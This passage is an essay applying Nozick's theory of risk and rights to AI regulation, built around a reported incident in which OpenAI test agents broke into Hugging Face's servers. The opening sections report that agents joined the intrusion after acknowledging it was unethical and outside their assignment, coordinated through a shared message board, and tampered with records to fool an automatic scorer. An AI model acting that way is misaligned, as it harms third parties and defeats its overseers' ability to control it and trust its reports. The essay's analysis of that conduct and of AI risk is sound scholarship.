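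The most useful evidence on whether this was an attack comes from the agents' reasoning logs, the text they write as they work. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined it. In their logs, they acknowledged that the activity was unethical and outside their assignment. The investigators found that agents joined because it looked useful for the shared cheating effort and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers." In one log quoted by OpenAI, an agent warned against "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted the word GO with a six-minute deadline. At least one agent refused outright, calling the activity malicious in its log. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong highlighted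 that log and asked for the agent's name so that people could honor it.

This evidence has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which they read largely with AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they note. A reasoning log is also text that the system produced, and it may not show what caused the behavior. But the logs match the agents' messages and actions, so they are probably a fair guide to what the agents were doing, even if not to whether they had anything like a motive.

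### Attack or accident?

Hugging Face called the intrusion an attack before anyone knew where it had come from. According to Scientific American, the company wrote that the campaign matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. OpenAI came forward five days after that disclosure. The programmer Willison (2026) then described the event as both an attack and an accident in the title *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things."

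The word "accident" usually suggests harm as a side effect, as when a truck's brakes fail and it rolls into a shop. Hugging Face's losses weren't a side effect, because the agents selected the company as a source of information, looked for ways in and kept going when they met obstacles, as a burglar would. But the agents showed no sign of hostility toward Hugging Face. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. When they tampered with their records, they were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer.

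Whether this was an attack depends on whether anyone chose to violate the company's rights, not on hostility, since a burglar may bear the householder no ill will. If the agents' weighing of objections amounts to a choice, they were aggressors and don't meet Nozick's definition of innocent threats. Otherwise, they were more like the falling piano. Philosophers haven't settled which is right, but Hugging Face and the police could shut the agents out in either case.

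An essay in Breakthrough Journal makes the strongest case for treating AI systems as tools. Its writers, who say they have no special expertise in AI, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, and OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a poorly secured enclosure, with its usual safeguards off. The writers are not surprised that systems trained on human writing used methods that human hackers have used for decades. They find no clear evidence of dangerous misbehavior in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards, and they compare such tests to test flights, which push an aircraft until something fails.

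Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't reduce the developer's responsibility, just as a company whose test plane crashes into someone's house is still responsible for the damage. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, but Greenblatt attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that OpenAI ran without its usual protections.

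Treating AI as a tool strengthens the case against the developer. Nozick allows people to do as they like with their tools except use them on others. If the agents were only tools, OpenAI was using them, and what they did to Hugging Face was something OpenAI did, though by accident. Treating them as independent agents tends to excuse the firm, much as parents aren't guilty of a grown son's burglaries. Grossman, who thinks fears of an AI apocalypse distract from present harms, gives an example of this excuse. Israeli officers reportedly felt morally absolved of killing civilians because they believed the AI that selected the targets had made the choice. A libertarian who wants to protect developers from regulation should therefore be wary of insisting that AI is just a tool.

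OpenAI can be faulted on several counts. According to Axios' summary of the company's own findings in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), it missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to the test but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, but it resumed testing on July 7. The company also says that the safeguards in its commercial products would have recognized the break-in as unsafe. A commentator for WeLiveSecurity, a security company's blog, concludes that "this was a human failing to control the AI agents involved."

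In OpenAI's defense, it had turned the safeguards off to find out what the models could do, which is useful to know before releasing them. It had also tried to isolate the agents, and it says the people running the response in early July did not understand the significance of the message board. It admits that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a quicker response. Whether this was recklessness or ordinary carelessness is debatable, but it wasn't a natural disaster, and a rights-based state would have good grounds for holding the firm responsible for the damage.

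The incident is much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* cites it in support of the view that loss of control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, but acknowledges that such incidents have not yet caused significant damage. Stealing data is far less harmful than ending civilization, so that forecast would need other evidence to support it.

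### Does Ball's limit follow from his premise?

In a Hyperdimensional essay published two months before the break-in, Ball says that national defense is a key reason for having a state. He concludes, "Catastrophic risks therefore necessarily implicate Leviathan," using the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. But he means only risks from human "misuse or abuse" of AI. He expressly excludes existential risks, which he describes as the notion that the AI will "have a desire to kill or enslave humanity."

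That exclusion would follow from his premise if national defense meant protection against human enemies only. A minarchist who holds the rights reading might say something close to this, but Ball's argument is about likelihood. He writes that he does not believe AI will kill everyone "or at least, being unable to prove a negative," that he is skeptical. His other remarks also concern likelihood. When 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, asked him in an interview why he thought it fairly unlikely that a superintelligence would become an enemy of humanity, he answered mainly in terms of incentives. He explains his position at length in Hyperdimensional's *2023*, an essay subtitled "Why I am Not a Doomer." A critical reply called *What if superintelligence is just weak* attributes to him the view that superintelligence won't be all that powerful. It objects that an AI system needn't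 be omnipotent to wipe people out, as long as it is better than they are.

If the exclusion depends on likelihood, it should change when the estimate changes. A low estimate is a reason to spend and interfere less, but it doesn't put a danger outside national defense, since countries keep armies against invasions they consider improbable. So Ball's defense premise, as he states it, covers loss of control as soon as the danger is serious enough to plan for, and much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how serious it is. His other reasons for regulating, such as firms' weak incentives, apply just as well to a disaster nobody intended.

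He may have sound practical reasons for drawing the line where he does. He opposes almost all AI regulation and can point to misuse as a danger that few people dispute in principle. Even so, Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* reports that many of his former friends among the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, denounced him as a turncoat after he co-wrote a newspaper article calling for "appropriate guardrails."

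The break-in fits neither part of Ball's definition. No human misused the agents, unless running them with reduced safeguards counts as abuse, and nothing in their published logs suggests they wanted to kill or enslave anybody. If agents pursuing a test score broke into a power company and people died, Ball's definition would not clearly cover the deaths, although he names power plants among the targets he worries about. He wrote before the incident. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) announced that he would start at OpenAI on July 6, five days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

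A minarchist could repair the definition by adding harm caused by a developer's carelessness. That would suit the rights reading, since the victims would still be suffering from something somebody did to them without their consent. The drawback for a libertarian is that the law would then cover not only criminals and foreign enemies but also decisions inside a firm that meant no harm, such as letting the test continue after the alert of June 27.

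## When may the state stop a risky activity before anyone is harmed?

After an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, the victim can demand compensation from whoever caused it. Libertarians like this arrangement because it leaves people free to act and holds them responsible for the results. Compensation is no use after extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. The state may act earlier only if exposing people to a danger can violate their rights before anything has gone wrong. Nozick devotes a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* to this question and admits that risk poses serious problems for a theory of natural rights.

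### Why not let people pay afterwards?

Nozick pictures a person's rights as a boundary around him. Others may cross it with his consent, as a surgeon does. If he doesn't consent, a legal system could still allow the crossing as long as the person responsible pays full compensation, enough to leave the victim no worse off than if it hadn't happened. Or it could forbid the crossing by adding a penalty to the compensation.

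One problem Nozick finds with the first option is that some wrongdoers escape. Suppose a thief gains G if he escapes, and the police catch him with probability p. If caught, he must pay compensation (C) and the cost of catching and trying him (E), and he bears the personal cost of arrest and trial (D). Theft is worthwhile for him whenever p × (C + D + E) is less than (1 − p) × G. If the police catch one thief in ten, a $1,000 theft is worth the risk unless the total cost of being caught is above $9,000, so compensation alone will deter very few thieves. In the case of extinction, p is zero, because nobody survives to collect. The developer would die too, but that deters him only if he believes in the danger.

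Full compensation is also unfair because it leaves the victim only as well off as before and gives the whole gain to the person who crossed the boundary. If the two had bargained beforehand, they would have split the gain.

Nozick finds a third reason, fear, more interesting. A man who hears that someone slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the money was worth the injury. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," he will spend the month afraid. The attacker could compensate his victim for the fear as well as the injury, but nobody compensates the people who were afraid but never attacked. Nozick concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in banning acts that people would fear even if they were sure of being paid. People would not have this fear about a stranger who might take their car if they knew he would pay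 them fully for it.

Fear is a weak basis for AI policy because people don't fear a dangerous project they haven't heard of. Nozick also wonders whether people who grew up among random dangers would stop noticing them, which would make his explanation based on fear fairly shallow. A state that relied on fear alone would have to permit an extinction risk that the public had got used to.

A better reason is that nobody can compensate the victims of some harms. If people may cross a boundary only when they compensate those they harm, acts that cause such harms are forbidden in practice. Nozick suggests a way to compensate people for death, but it cannot cover extinction. Under his scheme, the law could award a payment to the estate of anyone killed, and people could benefit from that payment while alive by selling the right to it to a company. No company would buy a right that it could collect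 only after everyone was dead.

### How much risk is too much?

The risk of killing people isn't enough to justify banning an activity, because driving carries that risk too. Nozick asks how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the risk is itself a violation. He considers using expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. An act would violate a person's rights if its expected harm to him reached some fixed amount.

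It is hard to say how much expected harm a risk must carry before it violates rights. Setting the threshold at the smallest harm that violates rights when it is certain to happen would rule out ordinary driving. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights. If a man values his life at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing him has an expected cost of a penny, and people who drive regularly through a neighborhood impose risks of roughly that size on its residents. Any higher threshold looks arbitrary. Nozick finds it hard to imagine a principled place to draw the line, and he reports that nobody has produced a satisfactory theory that avoids drawing one.

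Nozick still thinks some cases are clear. In one, a person plays Russian roulette on someone else with a gun that has 100,000 chambers. Nozick assumes that others may forbid this, and asks only whether they would owe the player anything in the absurd case where he had no other way to enjoy himself. In another, a country spins a roulette wheel that will bring war on its neighbor with a probability of 0.025, and the neighbor may act in self-defense.

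Forecasts of AI risk can be compared with these two examples. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. When the question covered only cases where this happened because people couldn't control AI, the median was 10 percent. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so these estimates are rough.

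In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters," people with excellent records of predicting world events, debated for months. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports that the median expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the risk. The worried group, all experts, estimated a 20 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, estimated 0.12 percent. AI has advanced a great deal since these studies, so a court today would need new estimates.

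The table counts every catastrophe as 8 billion deaths, so its figures are too high for surveys that also included outcomes short of extinction.

| Chance of death | Source of the figure | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Nozick's 100,000-chamber gun, if aimed at everyone at once | 80,000 |
| 0.12% | Skeptical group, 2024 | 9.6 million |
| 0.38% | Median superforecaster, 2023 | 30 million |
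| 2.5% | Nozick's roulette wheel, if losing meant death | 200 million |
| 3% | Median expert in the tournament, 2023 | 240 million |
| 5% | Median AI researcher, 2024 | 400 million |
| 20% | Worried group, 2024 | 1.6 billion |

A utilitarian would look at the last column, whereas Nozick's proposed test concerns the harm to each person. Under that test, someone who faces a 5 percent chance of being killed has the same complaint whether he faces it alone or with everyone else. So a minarchist can object to the risk without adding up lives, which matters because Nozick refuses to sacrifice one person for a larger total. Even by the skeptical group's estimate, each person's chance of dying is 120 times what it would be with the 100,000-chamber gun.

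But the forecasts cover the whole industry for most of a century, while the state would be restraining particular firms. Suppose the risk is spread evenly across ten developers and 76 years. On the skeptics' estimate, each developer imposes a risk of about one in 630,000 per year, well below the risk from the gun. On the worried group's estimate, the figure is about one in 3,800, which is 26 times the risk from the gun. Real risk would not be spread so evenly, and the most advanced systems would probably account for most of it. Still, forecasters disagree so widely that whether the state may stop any single firm could depend on whose estimate it uses.

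Nozick recognizes that several acts may each be too safe to forbid but together too dangerous to allow. He thinks people may forbid the combined risk, but he denies that any group, including the dominant protective association, is entitled to choose who may continue. The people creating the risk could agree to limit themselves, perhaps by handing out a fixed number of permits at random, but each would do better by staying out of the agreement while the others held back. AI firms that each want a general slowdown face much the same problem. If no single firm's work is dangerous enough to forbid, a Nozickian state has no authority to pick the ones that must stop.

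### When the harm depends on someone's later choice

Nozick considers more than the probability of harm. In a section called "Preemptive Attack," he compares the country with the roulette wheel to a country that is merely arming itself and might attack once it is strong enough. Even if the chance of war is the same in both cases, he allows the neighbor to attack only the country with the wheel. That country has already made its choice, and the outcome now depends on luck, while the arming country would still have to decide to attack. He is writing about war, but the distinction also applies within a country.

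Nozick tentatively suggests that an act is not wrong, and nobody may prohibit it, if it is "harmless without a further major decision to commit wrong." The test is whether the act would be wrong if the agent were firmly set against taking that further decision. The exception is an act that is "a planned prelude to the further wrong action." A man may therefore buy a rifle even though he might someday murder someone with it, but not as a step in a murder he is planning.

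Nozick then offers several versions of the principle. The strictest let others prohibit only the last wrong decision that leads to the harm, or only the point at which that decision becomes irreversible. A weaker version lets them prohibit any wrong decision and the actions based on it, as well as dangerous actions that need no further wrong decision to cause harm.

Loss of control fits that last clause well. If a firm switches on a system that may escape and kill people, the danger is just as great even if everyone there is resolutely opposed to killing. Others may then forbid switching it on if the chance of harm is "high enough," although Nozick doesn't say how high that is.

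Misuse is different because an AI system that could help a terrorist design a virus harms nobody until a terrorist uses it. Nozick says his principle, as first stated, would protect even someone who publishes the plans of banks' alarm systems, since robbers must still decide to rob. A developer who publicly releases a powerful model could claim the same protection.

Under Nozick's principle, the state has more room to restrict developers over loss of control, if the danger is real, than over misuse. Ball's position is nearly the reverse. He accepts regulation of catastrophic misuse but leaves out loss of control because he considers it unlikely. A supporter of the minimal state who shares Ball's view of the probabilities therefore has little ground for restricting developers, although the state may still pursue terrorists vigorously.

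It doesn't help developers much to argue that an AI system is itself an agent, so that a catastrophe would depend on its later wrong decision. The robber exists whether or not anyone publishes the alarm plans, whereas the developer creates the AI system and shapes how it behaves. Nozick is concerned with whether "the thrust toward wrong already has been made" and has passed out of the person's hands. Once a system is running and its developer can no longer stop it, the developer has already done their part in any catastrophe that follows.

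The principle protects most of the work that leads up to a dangerous system. Buying computer chips or training a small model is harmless unless someone later uses the chips or the model dangerously. A firm's plan to test a large model before release does not guarantee that training it is harmless, because things can go wrong inside the laboratory. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began during a laboratory test. Running such a system at all may be the dangerous act.

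### Is it wrong to hand a weapon to a known criminal?

One reply about misuse is that a developer who releases a dangerous tool to people he knows to be criminals has already done wrong, like a shopkeeper who sells a knife knowing what the customer plans to do with it. The state then need not wait for a criminal to decide to use the tool.

Nozick's text gives this reply some support. He rejects the idea that a crime carries a fixed amount of responsibility, so that one person's share reduces what is left for others. Two people who commit a murder together may each receive the full punishment, and a man who persuades another to kill can be guilty even though the killer chose freely. He also says the clearest candidates for prohibition are acts whose only possible purpose is to help wrongdoers. That would include a service that sold virus designs to extremist groups, but not a general chatbot,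 since nearly all its users want something harmless.

The case for stopping a developer depends on what he knows, and he usually can't tell which of his customers are dangerous. Road builders know that bank robbers will use their roads, but nobody thinks the builders are accomplices. The comparison is weaker if the tool lets one person kill millions, because a single dangerous customer is then enough to cause a catastrophe. A crowd of customers with a 2.5 percent chance of including such a person is as dangerous to the victims as Nozick's roulette wheel.

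Nozick has to answer that choice differs from luck because the person who chooses can be held responsible. That is reasonable when the police can catch one robber and deter the next, but it is a poor answer to a man willing to die in a plague he made. Nozick says that the distinction "appears theoretically significant" and that he need not supply the theory behind it. Without that theory, a minarchist can reasonably doubt that the distinction should protect someone who gives the public a tool for mass murder. It is easier to defend letting developers release general tools while requiring them to cut off customers they have good reason to suspect.

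Nozick later discusses preventive restraint, his term for any restriction on people meant to reduce the risk that they will violate rights. Examples include imprisoning someone because he is likely to commit a crime, making him report to an official every week, and limiting who may own guns. Requiring AI firms to report regularly on their most capable systems would be a mild form of such restraint. Nozick notes that these measures can't be rejected simply because they come before any harm, since every legal system that bans private revenge is also preventive. The objection has to be that the harm depends on wrong decisions the person has not yet made. Where people are "merely mechanisms now set into operation," he thinks restraint may be legitimate. This description fits an AI system quite well, though it is hard to accept for a human being.

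### What would a court have to know?

Courts usually ask in civil cases whether a claim is more likely true than not, and in criminal cases they require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Even the worried group's 20 percent estimate meets neither standard for the claim that a particular AI system will kill everyone.

The claim to test is that someone imposed a risk, rather than that harm would have followed. Someone who plays Russian roulette on a stranger with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver has a one-in-six chance of killing him. A court can be sure beyond reasonable doubt that he imposed that risk, even though the stranger would probably have lived. The standard of proof governs how sure the court must be of the facts, and a separate rule governs how much danger is too much. With AI, nobody can determine the risk by inspection, as they could with a revolver. The skeptical group puts it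 at about 1 in 800 and the worried group at 1 in 5, and neither can show the other to be wrong.

A judge might average the estimates, weighting each by its chance of being right. Even if he gave the worried group only a 1 percent chance and the skeptics 99 percent, the average would be about 0.32 percent, nearly three times the skeptics' own figure. A small chance of a very large risk can easily dominate the calculation. This makes the method dangerous, because anyone with a frightening enough story could get a business closed. Rothbard made this complaint about Nozick in the 1970s, writing that once the state may use force against risky activities, "the sky is the limit."

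Nozick proposed a principle for deciding when one person may punish another without being certain of his guilt, and it could also limit such claims. If a person knows that an act would violate someone's rights unless some condition holds, he may not do it until he has confirmed from "the best feasible position" that the condition holds. For example, he may not fire a rifle through a closed door merely because he believes the room is empty.

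Applied to AI, the principle would require developers to first establish that they can control any system they know would endanger the public if they couldn't. Because the principle requires knowledge that the act would be wrong if the safeguard failed, it would cover a system that had already proved able to break into other companies' computers, but not obviously one that someone merely imagines becoming dangerous. Developers are usually in the best position to run the tests because they know their own systems best, but they also have the strongest motive to read the results favorably.

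The same principle limits the state. Forcing a firm to stop violates its rights unless the firm really is imposing too great a risk, so officials must also check that it is before they act. Nozick recognizes that two groups may each sincerely consider the other's methods dangerous, and he doubts that any procedure could settle their disagreement. He thinks people must tolerate methods about as risky as their own but may forbid far riskier ones, and the estimates here, 0.12 and 20 percent, are far apart.

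A court could largely avoid the extinction figure by asking for strong proof of particular facts, for example that a system had escaped its containment, that the firm had ignored its own alarms, or that tests of its safeguards had failed. Witnesses and records can settle such facts, as OpenAI's records partly did after the break-in. The judge would still have to decide whether those facts show a danger large enough to forbid, but this requires a far narrower judgment about probability than estimating the chance of human extinction by 2100. Public warnings by AI executives about their own industry would also be some evidence, since people rarely exaggerate the dangers of a business that makes them rich, though some may do so to impress investors.

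### Can compensation make a prohibition rightful?

If the state forbids a firm's work because it is too risky, it may be stopping a firm that would never have hurt anybody. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who forbid a risky act for their own safety must compensate those they restrict for the resulting disadvantage. His example is a man with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive. He might never have had an accident, and in a society built around cars the ban leaves him much worse off than other people, so those it makes safer owe him taxis or a chauffeur.

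In *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, the philosopher Warren (2026) objects to this reasoning. He argues that rights normally forbid crossing a person's boundaries without consent, apart from a few exceptions such as imminent catastrophe, and that Nozick adds an exception for compensated risk without a principled limit. Warren also objects that Nozick lets the dominant association forbid methods merely because it doesn't know enough about them. More fundamentally, he thinks Nozick blurs the line between starting to cross someone's boundary, as an armed robber does when he tries to enter a house, and merely making a crossing more likely, as some known robbers do when they meet for pizza. Warren would let people defend themselves against an "aggressive action" in the ordinary sense of the words, without defining it by any probability.

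Warren's rule works well against a villain such as his Professor Evil, who builds a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button. Warren thinks people may kill a mad scientist to save the world. But he concedes in a footnote that his rule would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. Most people, including most libertarians, want drunk drivers off the road before they hit someone. A careful laboratory that builds a system it can't control is running a dangerous experiment. On Warren's view, the state might have to wait until the catastrophe was imminent and then appeal to an exception, which the claim about ordinary protection was meant to avoid. His objection is therefore a problem for anyone who wants the minimal state to deal with accidents as well as attacks.

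An older objection, which Warren quotes from the libertarian legal scholar Randy Barnett, is that paying for an aggression does not make it permissible. For example, someone who takes a car and leaves its full price in the driveway has still stolen it. Warren points out that this misreads Nozick, who allows compensation to justify interference only where the other person's activity was already endangering people. Even then, someone has to set the amount without a sale, which is a problem for libertarians because they usually believe that only voluntary exchange shows what something is worth.

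Varden (2009), in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, argues that compensation either adds nothing of substance to Nozick's account or plays a role that conflicts with his commitment to consent. If people have the right to stop a dangerous man, they seem to owe him nothing for doing so, and if they don't, paying him cannot give them that right. Nozick anticipates a version of this argument and calls it too short. He replies that people may have a right to forbid something only on condition that they pay, much as a customer may take goods from a shop only if he pays for them. This reply shows that such a right is coherent, but not that anyone has it. The shop comparison is also imperfect, because the shopkeeper agreed to the sale.

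Varden thinks a follower of Nozick can still answer the anarchist by giving up a different assumption, that individuals have a natural right to enforce justice themselves. Only a state could then enforce rights without wronging anyone. This would help a government that wants to stop an AI project, but libertarians would lose one of their main ways to show that a state has gone too far, which is to ask what a group of neighbors could do without a government.

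### What would AI developers be owed?

For AI firms, the dispute about compensation may make little practical difference, because the principle entitles them to very little. Nozick asks whether residents who stop a manufacturer from using an efficient but very dangerous process near their homes must compensate him for the money he loses, and answers, "Surely not." The principle covers disadvantage compared with the normal situation, not every loss of profit. A driving ban disadvantages the epileptic because almost everyone else drives, but the manufacturer can still earn a living by safer methods, as everyone else does.

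A large AI developer looks much more like the manufacturer. If the state forbade it to train systems above some level of danger, it could still sell its existing products and use its data centers for safer purposes, and its engineers could find other work. Its investors would lose the profits they had hoped for, but they would be no worse off than people who had invested in other businesses. Nozick admits that classifying actions is hard, since the manufacturer's dangerous process is also a riskier way of "earning a living." He allows that someone might deserve compensation if the forbidden activity were his only possible livelihood, but hardly any AI researcher is in that position.

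Nozick's argument also applies to firms that might start a dangerous project in order to be paid to stop. He imagines a neighbor who plans an ugly building only so that he can sell his promise not to build it. Buying that promise leaves the other residents no better off than if he did not exist, so he may charge only for what he gives up by not building, which is nothing. By the same reasoning, a developer who started a dangerous AI project only to be paid to stop could not charge what people would pay to survive.

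The state would owe more compensation if a prohibition reached ordinary people. A rule for a few giant training runs affects a handful of companies, but a rule strict enough to stop a determined individual might limit what people could do with their own computers. Nearly everyone uses a computer, so people who lost much of that use would be in the same position as Nozick's epileptic, who is forbidden to drive. The principle of compensation would require the state to pay them, and Nozick says the state should not impose the prohibition if the public thinks the extra safety is not worth the expense.

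## Could insurance and liability replace prohibition?

The minimal state includes courts, and libertarians usually prefer lawsuits to regulation. If courts made AI developers pay for all the harm they cause, developers might take enough care without the state forbidding anything. But a lawsuit can recover only what a firm owns, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more than that.

### Harms too large to pay for

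In his Hyperdimensional essay, Ball supposes that someone uses a model from the AI company Anthropic in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion in damage. Anthropic was worth about $800 billion when he wrote, so its owners could lose at most 16 percent of the damage, and the victims would bear the rest. A precaution that lowered the chance of the attack by one percentage point would be worth $50 billion to the possible victims but only $8 billion to the firm, so a firm that cares only about money wouldn't spend $20 billion on it.

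Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay "judgment-proof." Extinction is the extreme case, since no plaintiff or court would be left. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. Tort law, which lets people sue those who have injured them, therefore does not address most of the danger.

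The usual remedy is compulsory insurance, like the liability cover that most American states require of car owners. An insurer that is too lenient loses its own money on claims, so it has a reason to inspect the firm, charge more for dangerous practices and refuse the worst risks. Weil develops this idea in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), partly as an alternative to Ball's plan for private organizations that would check developers' safety. He objects that developers would choose and pay their own checkers, an arrangement that made credit-rating agencies lenient before the 2008 financial crisis.

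Insurers can be judgment-proof too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion as an amount insurers could mostly or entirely cover, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers could bear losses in the low tens of billions with difficulty. Ball's cyberattack would cost 250 times that $20 billion. Weil admits that premiums won't reflect extreme risks, because an insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has little reason to charge for it. Some insurers may not want the smaller risks either. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that many were preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies because they found the risks too broad and obscure to price.

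Investors could supply some of the missing money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes. Investors put up money in advance, collect a high return each year, and lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens. The proposal estimates that five large developers paying about $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover at first, a tiny fraction of $5 trillion. If nobody would buy the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers had assumed.

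Nozick asks whether the state may forbid a risky act merely because the person has neither the money nor the insurance to cover the harm. Many ordinary acts put other people at some risk, and a society that forbade them to everyone who couldn't cover the harm would hardly be free. But he also wonders why some people should "bear the costs of others' freedom." He thinks risks of death are the hardest case. If money can't make up for a death, the next best thing might be to pay everyone exposed to the risk, including those it never harms.

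### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has turned that idea into an argument addressed to strict libertarians. He begins with a neighbor whose factory spreads lead dust that threatens your child's health. Many libertarians would say that the neighbor must pay for the damage. If the damage might exceed his wealth, he needs insurance. If a hundred people each have a 1 percent chance of causing damage worth ten times their wealth, they can insure one another by each contributing about a tenth of what they own. Soares calls running such a risk without insurance "theft with extra steps," because the person who does it keeps the gains and leaves the losses to others.

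An ordinary insurance policy against destroying the world would cost almost nothing, since the insurer would never have to pay a claim. Soares therefore wants AI developers to pay everyone whose life they endanger in advance for bearing that risk. He points out that airplanes already expose the people below them to a small chance of death, for which a strict libertarian might charge the airline a very small amount. AI developers would owe far more, and he argues that until they can pay, a libertarian can tell them to stop without making an exception to libertarian principles.

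Soares means this as an argument about principle. When readers complained that the scheme was too vague, he agreed and said it wasn't a policy proposal. In his ideal world, nobody would trade with developers who didn't pay, and no one would need to use force. He doubts that any existing society could organize this. He instead advocates a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development, enforced by states, as a last resort.

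One reader tried to work out the bill, starting from the median superforecaster's 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100:

1. Value the world at 20 times its yearly output. With output of about $100 trillion, that is $2,000 trillion.
2. Multiply by 0.38 percent, which gives an expected loss of $7.6 trillion.
3. Divide by the 77 years that then remained before 2100, which gives about $100 billion a year.

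That is about $12 a year for each of 8 billion people. The reader called the total a vast underestimate because it leaves out the value of human life. It amounts to valuing each life at $250,000. At $10 million a life, the figure used earlier for the man who might be hit by a car, the yearly bill would be about $3.9 trillion.

The bill rises in proportion to the probability, and the 0.38 percent forecast dates from 2022. Some people were already much more worried. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the forecasting tournament's results, Scott Alexander recalls having put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent. The table applies the reader's method to a range of estimates. The skeptical and worried groups' estimates include some catastrophes short of extinction, so their bills are somewhat too high.

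| Chance by 2100 | Whose estimate | Yearly bill, world at $2,000 trillion | Yearly bill, $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | Skeptical group, 2024 | $31 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| 0.38% | Median superforecaster, 2023 | $99 billion | $3.9 trillion |
| 3% | Median expert in the tournament, 2023 | $780 billion | $31 trillion |
| 20% | Worried group, 2024 | $5.2 trillion | $210 trillion |
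| 33% | Alexander | $8.6 trillion | $340 trillion |

Weil describes AI as an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for computing power. The industry could conceivably pay the skeptics' bill in the third column, but it could not pay the experts' annual bill, which nearly equals the value of Anthropic in Ball's example. The last two bills in the fourth column exceed the world's output.

Alexander notes that the tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so a premium based on its forecast would include nothing for a disaster that killed billions and spared 10,000. The reader also worried that the method charges too much for small risks. A project with a 1-in-25-million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year. But that chance amounts to 320 expected deaths, so the charge is less absurd than it sounds.

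### Who sets the price, and who may refuse it?

Someone has to choose the probability used to set the premium. Soares suggests large betting markets with real money at stake, but nobody who bet on extinction could ever collect, so traders would have little reason to take that risk seriously. Car insurers can correct a bad estimate from their losses, but insurers against extinction could not. Survey answers can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. A comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cites a finding from the tournament report that the public's estimates of extinction risk were a million times lower when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. The commenter wondered whether experts would show the same effect. If the superforecasters' number fell that far, the $100 billion premium would become $100,000.

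A reader sympathetic to libertarianism objected that developers would pay for harm that officials expected them to cause, and that officials could abuse the same discretion against many other activities. Another mocked the argument by imagining a ban on gay sex, justified by the risk that God would smite the city or send a hurricane. The reply was that the hurricane claim is false and that courts exist to settle such facts. This reply works for hurricanes and for lead dust, which a chemist can measure, but it helps much less with AI, where a court has nothing comparable to measure. Followers of Rothbard would reject making developers pay at all, because he thought a threat had to be direct and immediate before anyone could answer it with force.

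Soares describes the payment as a trade, and people can refuse to trade. One reader said he would currently accept a 16 percent chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any sum if he already had $50 million. A single rich person who felt the same way could stop every AI project on Earth by refusing. Officials could prevent this by setting a standard price for everyone, but that would force him to sell, which libertarians normally condemn. Children also can't consent, and Nozick observes that a child who dies from such a risk never gets the benefit of imposing risks on others in turn.

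Developers might also offer to pay with the wealth they expect AI to create. Soares allows for this in principle, though he doubts that the future is theirs to give away. The reader who did the calculation saw a loophole. If OpenAI had planned to keep 10 percent of the universe and leave 90 percent to humanity, it could settle its debt by offering 91 percent. The extra share would be worth far more than $100 billion on paper, but the danger would be as great as before. If the state refused such promises, however, it might forbid a project with a 0.38 percent chance of killing everyone and a 99 percent chance of creating a perfect world. Some people would gladly accept that gamble, but they couldn't accept it for their neighbors, and the promise would be worthless if everyone died.

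### Paying for near misses

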